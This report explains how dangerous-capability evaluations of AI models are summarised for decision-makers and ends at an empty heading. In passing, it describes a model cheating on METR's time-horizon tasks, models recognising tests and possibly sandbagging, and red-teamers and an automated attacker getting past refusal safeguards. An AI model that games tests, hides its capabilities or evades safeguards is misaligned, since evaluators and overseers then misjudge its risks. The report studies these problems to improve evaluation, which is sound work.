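# Summarising dangerous-capability evaluations for decisions about AI models

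## What these summaries are and who uses them

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots and coding assistants, can be used for harm as well as good. A model that finds flaws in software can help an engineer fix them or an intruder exploit them. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would help cause severe harm, such as a major cyberattack or the making of a biological weapon. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and government institutes and independent groups run their own. The results can't simply be added together because they come in different units, such as percentages of questions answered correctly, hours of expert effort, and steps completed in a simulated attack. Someone then has to condense them for decision-makers who don't have time to read the test logs. In this report, a summary is any document or page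 that does this, whether it is one chart or two hundred pages.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and others from AI companies, universities and research institutes, made an early case for using evaluations in decisions about AI models. Shevlane and others wanted developers to find out whether a model has capabilities that could cause extreme harm and whether it is inclined to use them. The answers would inform decisions about training (whether to continue with a model that shows warning signs), deployment (whether to release it, to whom and with what limits) and security (how well to protect it from theft). Companies have since adopted much of this, mostly by choice. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. These frameworks describe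 how a company will manage the risks of more capable models.

### Four kinds of evidence

The cheapest evidence comes from question benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that a computer can mark. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested advanced models since November 2023, keeps two private sets, one in chemistry and one in biology, each with over 280 open-ended questions. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), human experts, most with PhDs, scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology, and the best models have beaten the biology figure since early 2024. AISI also sets longer written tasks, such as writing a complete laboratory protocol, and uses other models to grade the answers. High scores show that a model has knowledge a misuser might want, but not that a person could act on it.

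Other evaluations give tasks to an AI agent, which is a model with tools, such as a command line, that let it carry out a job of many steps. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a cyber range, a network of computers built to be attacked. The range, Zero Energy, imitates a company with good security and has no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took it over in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The result is good evidence that these models can carry out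 a long intrusion alone, but much weaker evidence that they could do so against a company whose staff would notice the attack.

In expert red-teaming, skilled people attack a model or its safeguards. AISI's testers timed how long they needed to get two leading models, released six months apart, to answer biological misuse requests that the models had been trained to refuse. It took 10 minutes with the earlier model and more than seven hours with the later one. These times measure human effort, so they depend on who the experts were. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. It also managed to bypass the safeguards of every system it tested.

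Human trials measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with what they already had. In one AISI trial, people without scientific training wrote a protocol for a virology procedure. Those with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are easy to mistake for success rates. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 54% succeeded with the model, which is 2.7 times the success rate. Someone with a feasible protocol would also still have to do the laboratory work. Trials of this kind come closest to measuring what matters for misuse, but they are slow and need volunteers, so most summaries include few of them.

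### Terms needed to read a result

*Elicitation* is the prompting, tools, computing budget and tuning that testers use to get a model's best performance. For example, AISI spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions around one model, and the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved set-up also needed only about 13% of the computing budget to match a score that the original could reach. A low score may therefore reflect too little effort on elicitation. AISI says it may generally underestimate what models can do, partly because it often cannot fine-tune them (train them further for the task) and does not give them the largest possible budget.

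*Safeguards*, such as a monitoring program that blocks answers about weapons, are measures that stop people from misusing a capability. Testers can run an evaluation with safeguards off to measure what the model could do for someone who got past them or stole the model, or with safeguards on to measure what an ordinary customer can get.

A *threat model* is an explicit description of who might misuse a model, for what purpose and by what steps. In a simple one, a criminal gang with little technical skill uses a model to break into a hospital's network and demand a ransom. Without a threat model, nobody can tell which tests matter, because such a gang and a state intelligence service lack different skills and resources.

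A *threshold* is the capability at which a policy requires a stated action. For example, a company might commit to stronger safeguards once a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon. Evidence about whether a model has reached a threshold is often inconclusive. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out such help, which requires less evidence than showing that the models could provide it.

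### Three forms and three readers

A developer usually publishes a model report (also called a system card or model card) with a new model. Some reports open with a scorecard that gives a risk level for each category of harm, a format OpenAI proposed in 2023. Readers have to keep in mind that the developer knows its model best but also has a product to sell.

Independent public dashboards compare many models and add new ones as they appear. Some combine all the results into a single index. The people who run these dashboards have no product to defend, but they often have less access to the models than the developers do.

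A report to a regulator can contain test details that would be unsafe to publish. For that reason, AISI keeps the details of its high-risk tasks out of its public work. Until December 2025, it shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

The readers of these summaries differ more than the forms do. A release committee inside a company asks whether a particular model has crossed a threshold and, if so, whether the safeguards are good enough to release it. An industry-wide average is of little use to them. A government official asks whether the danger to the country is growing and whether the government should act, so the trend across many models matters more than any single model. Outsiders such as legislators and network defenders have no say over the model. Legislators ask whether the law needs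 to change, and network defenders ask how to protect their own organisation's computers.

There were examples of the last two kinds of use at the end of 2026. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that the world was nearing a "dangerous tipping point", at which AI systems could build themselves without human control. ITPro traces his remarks to AISI's finding that the length of cyber task a model can complete alone was doubling every eight months, and later in under five months. That finding supports the claim that progress is fast, but by itself it is not evidence about systems that build themselves, because it covers only cyber tasks.

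For defenders, the example is the Zero Energy test. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's adviser on computer security, responded to it with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, warned against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. He still told organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, and to take offline any old systems that they cannot patch or monitor. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Haigh admitted none of this advice was new, so the result gave defenders less time to do the same work.

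### One summary read closely

AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* on 18 December 2025, after two years of tests on more than 30 models. The government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes it as an accessible account of what the most advanced systems can and cannot do. The report has a two-page executive summary, followed by a page of "key capability milestones" with three charts and a sentence or so of text for each. A busy reader may stop there, so it matters how much a reader can soundly conclude from that page alone.

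| Panel | What AISI plots | Dated values from the report |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Average success rate on tasks at four levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner, expert | Apprentice tasks: under 9% in late 2023, 50% in the third quarter of 2025. First expert task completed in the second quarter of 2025 |
| Autonomy | Average success rate on basic precursor skills, simplified self-replication and simplified AI research | Software tasks of over an hour: under 5% in late 2023, 42% in mid-2025 |
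| Chemistry and biology | Scores relative to PhD-level experts on three protocol-writing tasks (bacteriology, virology, chemistry) | First feasible protocols in late 2024 |

Each panel plots the best result so far against model release date. The step line can rise or stay flat but never fall, so a weak new model doesn't change it. AISI does not name the models, and the best model at virology may not be the best at chemistry, so the lines together may describe a combination of skills that no single model had. The chart is therefore useful to an official who wants to know what the best models can do in each field, but not to a committee considering one model. AISI says it did not design the report to compare models or developers.

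The text beside the charts does not quite match them. Beside the autonomy panel, AISI gives the success rate on hour-long software tasks, but the panel divides tasks by type, not length, so a reader cannot find that number in it. The chemistry and biology text covers question-answering, protocols and troubleshooting, while the panel covers only protocols. AISI also defines apprentice level inconsistently, as under one year of experience in the cyber text but one to three years in the glossary of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. This affects any comparison between the models and people with a given level of experience.

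The chemistry and biology panel needs the most care. A position above the expert line means that a model's protocol scored better than an expert's, not that the protocol would work. To judge that, readers need a later chart that gives the actual scores on a 10-point scale, where any protocol scoring under five lacks an essential component. AISI checked some of the protocols in a laboratory.

AISI repeated each task 10 times per model unless it states otherwise, and gives error bars where they apply. It reports the standard error *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the success rates across *n* tasks. If there were 25 tasks and the standard deviation were 0.4, the standard error would be 0.08, or eight percentage points. The error bars account for chance in which tasks are in the set, but not for weak elicitation, which would lower all the success rates.

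Readers can reasonably conclude from this page that the best models improved on AISI's tests in all three domains between 2023 and 2025, and that in cyber they had become moderately reliable at junior-level tasks but were only just beginning to complete expert-level ones. Readers could easily overrate the expert-level milestone, which marks only the first time any model completed any such task.

The page omits several things that a decision would need, though AISI covers most of them later in the report. No panel has a threshold. The expert baseline is a comparison, and nobody has to act when a model passes it. The page also leaves out safeguards and uplift, so the charts cannot show what a member of the public could get from these models or how much that would help them. Success on separate tasks is weak evidence that a model could complete a whole attack. One of AISI's cyber ranges has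 nine stages, and the report gives results only for the first three. Models increasingly completed the easiest of those three but seldom the other two. The page also does not show how soon a capability spreads to models that anyone can download, a lag that AISI put at four to eight months.

The cyber values are also old, because the report covers no model released after October 2025. Its executive summary gives the doubling time for cyber tasks as roughly eight months but omits that this was an upper bound, as the body of the report explains, and that progress might be faster. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that by February 2026 AISI had cut its estimate to 4.7 months, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. The article also reports that two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, beat that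 trend by a wide margin. Mythos Preview also finished a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts. Zero Energy is harder still, and the newest models solve it every time.

AISI has said it aims to publish regular editions, but its list of posts had no second edition on 25 November 2026. Anyone who wants AISI's current view of cyber capability has to piece it together from separate posts. A new edition would probably need a different cyber panel, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in the suite AISI uses to estimate the doubling time.

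## Choosing what to test and recording each result

Most summaries are in effect tables, even when written as prose. Each row covers one kind of harm and records how a model did on the relevant tests. Before anyone can combine results or assign a risk level, the writer has to choose the rows, then record each result in enough detail for a reader who saw none of the testing to interpret it.

### Which harms get a row

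There is no agreed list of risks to test for. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, names four risks that signatories must assess for their most advanced models. Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety, began monitoring leading models in late 2025 for a different set of four. Developers make their own choices about which risks to include. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, lists the harms that twelve developers' policies cover.

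| Category | EU Code of Practice | Policies that cover it, out of METR's twelve | Concordia AI at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes, with radiological and nuclear | 11 | Yes, as two domains |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | 11 | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Not as a category of its own | 6 | No |
| Loss of control, misalignment or self-replication | Yes | 4 | Yes |
| Manipulation or persuasion | Yes | 2 | No |

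The cyber count includes Cohere, whose policy mentions only malware. Microsoft's "advanced autonomy" category is counted under automated AI research because it includes that capability. METR compiled its list in December 2025, so some of it may be out of date. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks by July 2026.

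Developers leave out manipulation more often than any other category. METR describes the concern as malicious users manipulating people on a large scale, for example to interfere in an election, and lists only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA as covering it. OpenAI tracked persuasion in the first version of its framework and dropped it from the second. A developer could defend leaving it out on the grounds that the harm is spread over many people, so it is hard to say when it becomes severe, and that rules against political misuse may deal with some of it.

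Once a developer drops a category, it has much less reason to run the same test on every new model. If the question becomes urgent two years later, nobody will have past results to compare with the newest model's. Test results also won't trigger stronger safeguards, because the policy has no threshold for that harm. An election official who finds nothing about manipulation in the summary may take that as good news. It would be better to keep the category's row in the summary and write "not tested" in it.

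Two summaries of the same AI model could differ because they chose different things to test, even if every test in both were sound. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, cites research on a similar problem among six agencies that rate companies on environmental, social and governance performance. The correlations between their ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Differences in what the agencies chose to rate contributed 38% of the disagreement.

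Rows can also be too broad. OpenAI has a single category for biological and chemical harm and treats GPT-5 as High in it. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists at least six groups of tests for that category, including long written questions about biological threats and troubleshooting of virology experiments. A reader who sees only "High" cannot tell how much of the evidence is about chemistry. Concordia AI avoids this by treating biological and chemical harm separately.

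### An actor and a harm for each row

A row headed "biological weapons" is still too vague to test, because the same test score can be alarming if the model is helping a novice and nearly irrelevant if it is helping an expert. In OpenAI's framework, which METR quotes, a model reaches High if it gives meaningful help to novices who want to create known biological or chemical threats. It can reach Critical by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. A model that explains basic laboratory technique very well might reach High but be nowhere near Critical, because an expert already knows the technique.

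Zhang compared how the twelve developers with published policies described the people they were worried about, as of April 2026. Magic was the most specific. One of its cyber scenarios has a malicious actor with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing. Other developers used labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without explaining them, and Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA described nobody. When two developers have different people in mind, their results may look comparable when they are not, because each measures how much a model adds from a different starting point.

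Zhang's remedy is to describe every actor by the same six attributes. Each has five tiers, except infrastructure, which has four.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication with AI models | Writes prompts in an existing interface | Finds capabilities that nobody thought possible |
| Prior knowledge of the field | None that is relevant | Intuitive mastery |
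| Organisational capacity | One person or a cluster of up to four | An institution of 100 or more |
| Infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large facilities that can run for long periods |
| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time | Under 24 hours | Over six months |

The attributes vary independently, which is useful because real groups are often strong in some respects and weak in others. Zhang gives the example of a small cell of extremists with little money or equipment but a lot of knowledge and time. A single label such as "moderately capable" would hide these differences.

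The tiers also affect how testers should score a model. Zhang asks whether testers should count a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds, or any of 100. If a model has a 2% chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts (1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.10) and an 87% chance in 100. An actor with $500 and one evening might be limited to five attempts, while a patient and well-funded group could make 100. The relevant success rate therefore depends on who is using the model.

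Zhang built the taxonomy as a master's project, using published research on terrorism, biosecurity and cybersecurity. Anyone who adopts it should check that two people assessing the same group assign it the same tiers. But even a rough profile is more useful to a reader than the word "novice".

The row also needs a named harm. Meta's framework, in the version METR quotes, pairs each harm with a type of actor. One outcome is the spread of known, medium-impact biological and chemical weapons to actors of low and moderate skill. Another is new, high-impact biological weapons in the hands of highly skilled actors. These would make good row headings because a tester can ask what each group currently lacks and whether the model supplies it.

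### What a test can establish

The developer next needs to decide how to argue from a test result to a conclusion about risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three common approaches. The forum is an industry body for AI developers, so it is well placed to describe what companies do but is not a neutral judge of whether those practices are enough.

A relative assessment compares a new model with one that the developer has already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model released without special safeguards, the developer can argue that it adds no new risk. If it scores about the same as a model that was safe only because of its safeguards, the new model needs similar ones. This comparison takes little work and is usually enough for models well behind the leading ones.

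A relative assessment depends on the earlier judgement being right, so the entry should name the reference model. The forum accepts modest increases in score when a model is far from any threshold. But if each model is compared only with the one before it, several modest increases can add up to a large one unnoticed. Many developers therefore decide in advance how large an increase, or how much time, will trigger fuller tests. A relative assessment can also miss a new kind of ability. A model that has learned to operate a computer may be more useful than its predecessor to someone who wants to misuse it, even if both get the same score on a question-answering benchmark.

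A bottleneck assessment tests whether a model helps with one step that experts believe stops people from causing the harm. If novices lack practical laboratory skill, testers check whether the model can get a novice through laboratory procedures. Finding that the model doesn't help is much more conclusive than finding that it does. If the step is truly necessary and the model doesn't help with it, the novice is still stuck, however good the model is at everything else, but a novice who does get help may still fail at another step.

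The main weakness of testing a bottleneck is that experts may pick the wrong step, or there may be a way round it. A model that fails today may also pass next year with better tools. The forum adds that testers usually examine one model at a time, whereas someone misusing AI could plan with one model and work out the details with another.

In a threat simulation, people or models attempt a long stretch of the scenario. One example is an uplift trial in which novices attempt a harmless version of a sequence of laboratory steps. Developers don't have to guess which step matters, but simulations are expensive. The section "Judging what a misuser could do with the model" describes uplift trials in more detail.

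The Frontier Model Forum suggests starting with the approach that takes the fewest resources and moving to more demanding ones as the earlier ones stop giving reassurance, though it accepts that developers often run several at once. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) is the forum's first application of its general advice to a single field. In a summary, it matters most to state which approach each entry is based on. "Low risk" after a relative assessment means "no worse than the last model", which is a much weaker claim than "novices failed with the model's help".

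### Low, untested and unpublished

An empty cell in a table can mean that the developer tested the model and found little, that nobody tested it, or that somebody tested it and kept the result private. In the first case, the result may be reassuring if the test was good. In the second, the model needs a test, and in the third, the reader needs to ask the developer for the result.

An October 2026 count by SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, shows how often published safety results are missing. *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, in The Indian Express, carries Reuters' report of the count. The firm looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It could match a published safety result to a specific model for 31 of them, or 3.6%. Only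 nine of those had a result at or before launch. Results for the other 22 came too late for outsiders to use them to question the decision to release. The firm found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models, which suggests that the remaining 13 had some disclosure but no result that it could count.

The 3.6% figure measures what companies published, not whether they ran tests internally, as Baptista points out for Reuters in *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA ne publient les résultats*. It also comes without a comparable figure for American developers, so it cannot show that Chinese companies publish less than American ones.

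The percentage of models tested also depends on how models are counted. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) reports that the 857 models comprised 741 product models and 116 research models, and that SemiAnalysis did not apply a main model's result to its other sizes and versions. A company that tested only its main model but released it in ten sizes would therefore score 10%, while a company that tested and released only a main model would score 100%. For this reason, SemiAnalysis warned against using the percentages to rank companies by safety.

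The 31 is generous in another respect because SemiAnalysis counted results on toxicity, privacy and refusals as well as dangerous capabilities. It found no major Chinese developer that had released a leading text model with public dangerous-capability tests across cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. It rightly gave no credit for general statements. DeepSeek, for example, has a public document describing its safety evaluations and attack tests, but a description of a testing programme contains no result to enter in a particular model's row.

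Some results are public only in part. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT, a Chinese research institute, tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in July 2025. CAICT put one in its "controllable risk" category, three in "low" and nine in "medium". Most of the results CAICT reports are anonymous. A government official can learn from them that medium risk was common, but someone deciding whether to use a particular model usually can't find out how it was rated.

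The writer should give a date and state in words which of the three cases applies: "tested, low", "not tested", or "no published result found by 15 September 2026". An outsider can often honestly claim no more than the last.

### What to write down for each result

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a checklist for reporting a test so that outsiders can interpret it. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The checklist covers chemical and biological benchmarks, but most of its questions would suit a cyber test equally well. Each of its six parts guards against a different misreading.

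The first part is threat relevance. The developer explains which capability and threat model the test addresses, states what result would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability of concern, and gives a sample question with a response. Without this information, a reader may take a high score on textbook biology as evidence that a model can help make a weapon. A developer who sets the rule-out score after seeing the results can choose one that the model already meets.

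The next details to record are the number of questions, their type, and who or what marked the answers. Someone guessing on a four-option multiple-choice test will score about 25%, while the same score on open-ended questions takes some knowledge. For its o3 model report, OpenAI converted an existing benchmark, ProtocolQA, from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. McCaslin and colleagues accept that such changes can improve a test, but a reader unaware of them may compare the new score with old ones. If another AI model marked the answers, readers also need to know whether anyone checked its marks against a human's.

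The third part, elicitation, records the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the prompting and tools used, so that readers don't mistake a refusal for an inability. A model that declines 60 of 100 questions and answers the rest correctly scores 40%, but it might answer nearly all of them correctly for someone who gets past the refusals.

Under "performance", the developer gives the average or best score, the uncertainty, the number of runs and any results under other conditions. Otherwise a reader may mistake the best of 20 runs for a typical one, or a chance difference for progress.

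The fifth part is the baseline, usually how well people do on the same test. "Better than experts" can mean better than professors with a week and a library, or graduate students with ten minutes and no internet. If there is no human baseline, the developer explains why and offers another comparison.

The last part is interpretation, where the developer connects the conclusion to the evidence, says what would prove it wrong, and predicts how models will do in the near future. The report should also say how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and describe any notable disagreements. Without these details, readers tend to assume that a confident paragraph reflects careful and unanimous judgement, even if the work was rushed or someone objected.

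To grade a model report, a reader checks which of these details the developer has supplied for each test. Around 20 questions apply to each test, depending on how it was marked and whether it had a human baseline. The reader can answer the questions on interpretation once for the whole report. The grade covers only the quality of the reporting. A developer could do well by describing a poor test perfectly, so a STREAM grade can't serve as a safety rating.

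In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), Tom Reed and two co-authors applied version 1 of the STREAM standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports for being among the most detailed of spring 2025, so the comparison cannot show what an ordinary report is like. Reed also helped to write STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues intend to revise as testing practice develops.

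Some details on the checklist could help a misuser. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer omit these from the public report, show them to an independent body such as AISI, and print a statement from that body. The statement is more useful if it describes what the outside reviewers saw and whether they repeated any tests or only read the developer's account. It also helps if the reviewers can publish on their own. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation where two of STREAM's authors work, assesses models before release and has published its own report on one of them, GPT-5.5, which readers could compare with the developer's.

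*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much shorter record, based on a review of 68 papers about evaluation reporting. An EvalCard is a table of a model's benchmarks, metrics, prompting methods and scores. It also has fields for safety tests and for outside risk assessments, with the assessor's name and a link. The paper recommends that every card come with a procedure for challenging its claims, which STREAM's checklist does not include.

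The sample EvalCards show the limits of the short form. The card for the open model OLMo 2 gives a safety score of 80.6 but lists the metric as "N.A", so a reader cannot tell what was measured. The card for Qwen3-4B-Base has "N.A" in every safety field, so it is unclear whether Alibaba ran no safety tests or ran some and did not publish them. The sample cards also have no place for a threat model, a human baseline or a margin of error. EvalCards would work well as an index to a model's results, with each dangerous-capability entry pointing to a fuller STREAM-style record.

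### When one entry has several values

Even a well-documented test may not produce a single number. In June 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated in some attempts, where cheating means getting credit for a task without doing it as intended. The estimate was 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted those attempts.

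A summary should print all three values with the rule for each, because none is the only correct one. Counting cheating as failure gives the lowest value, which suits a reader who wants to know how much the model can do without cheating. It may understate the danger, because finding an unintended way to reach a goal is a skill an attacker would value. Counting cheating as success gives the highest value, but a trick that works on a test's scoring software may be useless anywhere else. If there is room for only one value, the writer should choose the rule before seeing the results and mention the range.

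Two testers can also get different values for the same model. A published claim placed the coding ability of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, between that of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, on standard benchmarks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model on its own software-engineering benchmark, which the model could not have seen in training, and GLM-5.2 scored well below the older Opus 4.6. Exposure to the standard benchmarks in training may explain part of the gap, though the tests also differed in other ways. Here the entry needs both values, along with who measured each one and on what test.

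### Why a result may be too low

A score will be too high if the model has already seen the questions, and too low if elicitation is weak. For a decision about severe harm, a score that is too low is usually more dangerous. AISI noticeably improved one model's cyber results in only two weeks, and someone trying to misuse a model may have months.

The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers match the effort to what the actor in the row could realistically manage. For a capable actor, this can mean testing a version of the model with its refusals reduced and some extra training for the task. The Forum also advises testers to separate faults that anyone could fix, such as a badly worded prompt, from real limits of the model. Since users keep finding better techniques after release, it suggests leaving a margin or giving the result an expiry date. A score of 30% from a quick test is best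 written as "at least 30%", because adjusting it upwards to a guess at the true figure would hide how limited the test was.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common and could let dangerous capabilities go unnoticed before release. If a model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging, its capability score will be too low. In a test of safeguards, a model that notices the test may refuse more often than it would with an ordinary user. Both effects make the model look safer than it is. According to The Indian Express, the Chinese government's latest AI safety framework lists models deceiving evaluators and concealing their capabilities as a risk.

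A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour, so an entry should not treat every sign of recognition as proof of a false result. Testers can search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested and compare its scores in attempts with and without them, though this method misses any recognition the model doesn't write down. They can also compare a low score with the model's results on similar tasks, since an unexplained dip in one dangerous field is a reason to investigate further.

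### A complete row

The row below is for an invented model and test. It uses Zhang's tiers for the actor and STREAM's six parts for the result.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harm | Ransomware shuts down a regional hospital network for more than a week |
| Actor | Five people with informal leadership. They can prompt a model but not modify it, know basic computing concepts, use public resources, and have $20,000 and three months |
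| Type of assessment | Bottleneck. Experts believe that such groups usually fail to take over a whole network after breaking into one computer |
| Ruled in or out | Set before testing: under 10% success means the bottleneck remains, over 50% means the model removes it |
| Test | 40 private tasks on simulated networks with no defenders. Software scores each attempt, and two engineers checked 50 of the scores by hand |
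| Model and safeguards | Same version as the released model, with refusals reduced and monitoring off |
| Elicitation | Command line and standard tools, $50 of computing per attempt, two weeks of improvements on separate practice tasks, no extra training |
| Result | 30% average success over 400 attempts, 10 per task. Standard error 6 points, so a 95% interval of about 18% to 42% |
| Other conditions | 18% with a tenth of the computing budget |
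| Cheating | 12 attempts exploited a flaw in the scoring software. They count as failures here; counting them as successes gives 33% |
| Signs of test awareness | The model mentioned a possible test in 36 attempts and succeeded in 10 of those (28%), close to its overall rate |
| Baseline | Six security testers with one to three years' experience, eight hours per task and the same tools: 55%. The developer's previous model: 12% |
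| Conclusion | Inconclusive. The model sometimes gets past the bottleneck. The test does not show that the group could complete an attack |
| What would change it | A result over 50% with extra training or better tools. The developer expects its next model to reach this within a year |
| Time and disagreement | Staff had nine days to interpret the results before release. One reviewer thought that the lack of defenders made the test too easy |
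| Publication | Published at launch without the tasks. An outside institute saw the tasks, repeated 40 attempts and confirmed the scoring |
| Review date | Six months after the test, or sooner if better tools appear |

Few decision-makers will read all of this for every harm, but the writer needs it to produce an accurate summary. A one-line summary of the row might be: "Ransomware by a small, unskilled group: at least 30% success at the key step (18% to 42%), with safeguards off and no defenders; inconclusive."

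## Keeping results separate or combining them into one score

The ransomware row describes one harm by one kind of group. A summary with several such rows gives the decision-maker several results to weigh against each other. The writer can show them side by side, as a profile, or combine them into a single number, called an index. This choice can change which of two models looks more dangerous.

One reason to report a profile of separate results is that the tests use different units, so anyone who adds up the results must first decide how to weigh them against each other. That decision is partly a judgement about values, such as how bad a cyberattack is compared with an epidemic, and people who see only the total will not notice that somebody made it. Separate results also help people choose a response. A high cyber result may call for limits on who can use certain features, while a high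 biology result may call for a different set of filters. An average of the two would not show which response is needed. AISI keeps its results separate.

The main argument for combining results into one score per model is that it is quick to read. An official who follows 30 models in four fields has 120 separate results to look at, and in practice will look at only a few. If the method stays the same, a single score can also show a trend over years in which individual tests are introduced and dropped. It also makes selective reporting harder. A developer with a dozen separate results can lead its announcement with the three that look best, but it can't do this with a score that an outsider calculates by the same rule for every model. The outsider could still choose the tests badly, but every model would be scored on the same ones.

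Another argument for an index, which supporters of profiles tend to underrate, is that a committee deciding whether to approve a release will combine the results somehow. Without a written rule, its members will weigh the results by impression, and those weights are even harder to see than the ones in a formula.

### A profile of the stages of misuse

For chemical and biological misuse, *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a profile with one entry for each stage a misuser has to get through: the model must know something dangerous, the person must get past its refusals, and the answer must be concrete enough to use. The assumed misuser has general scientific literacy but no expertise or laboratory, and can only send messages to a model through its commercial service. The researchers, at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, tested 12 commercial models from the Claude,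 GPT, DeepSeek and Kimi families.

For the knowledge entry, each model answered 3,773 four-option questions in biology and chemistry. Jin and colleagues converted the answers into an ability estimate that accounts for the difficulty of each question. For the defence entry, an automated attacker held 298 five-round conversations with each model, applying more pressure in each round and adapting to the model's replies. Another AI model, GPT-4o mini, then graded each conversation from 0 to 100, with higher scores for stronger resistance.

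The entry for harm gives the share of 200 open-ended questions on which the model gave no compliant answer, and the average severity, from 0 to 100, of its compliant answers. Jin and colleagues report both because a model that almost always complies can have the same average severity as one that almost never does. The table gives the results for four of the models, with knowledge shown as plain percentages because they are easier to read than the ability estimates.

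| Model | Knowledge questions correct | Defence | No compliant answer | Severity when it complies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.5% | 99.6 | 18.0% | 78.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.0% | 96.3 | 12.0% | 72.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.6% | 73.3 | 10.5% | 77.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 55.6% | 65.3 | 0.0% | 69.6 |

Jin and colleagues do not combine each row of this table into a single score. The ability estimates are in logits (logarithms of odds), defence and severity are points from two different marking schemes, and non-compliance is a proportion, so adding them would be meaningless. The measures also differ in direction, since high knowledge and severity mean more danger, while high defence and non-compliance mean less. No single measure is enough either. Knowledge alone overstates the danger of a model that reliably refuses, and defence alone understates the danger of a model whose few harmful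 answers are very usable. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 shares the highest defence score of the 12 models, but its answers are the most severe when it does comply.

The profile also shows change over time better than a single score does. Between March 2023 and August 2026, knowledge generally rose from one release to the next in every family. Defence rose from 65.3 to 96.3 across the GPT models but only from 60.2 to 73.3 across the DeepSeek models, and severity did not fall in any family with more than one model. A single score could have risen or fallen over the same period, depending on the weights.

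If the entries always ranked models in the same order, reporting all of them would add little. Jin and colleagues therefore compared how the entries rank the 12 models. The rank correlation, where 1 would mean the same order, was 0.557 between knowledge and defence, 0.469 between knowledge and severity, and 0.326 between defence and severity. Twelve models are too few for precise estimates, and the 95% interval for defence and severity, from −0.28 to 0.78, is consistent with a strong relationship or none. Jin and colleagues claim only that no entry is redundant, not that the entries are independent. The difference in units is a better reason for keeping the entries separate than these correlations are.

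### Silent filters and a lenient judge

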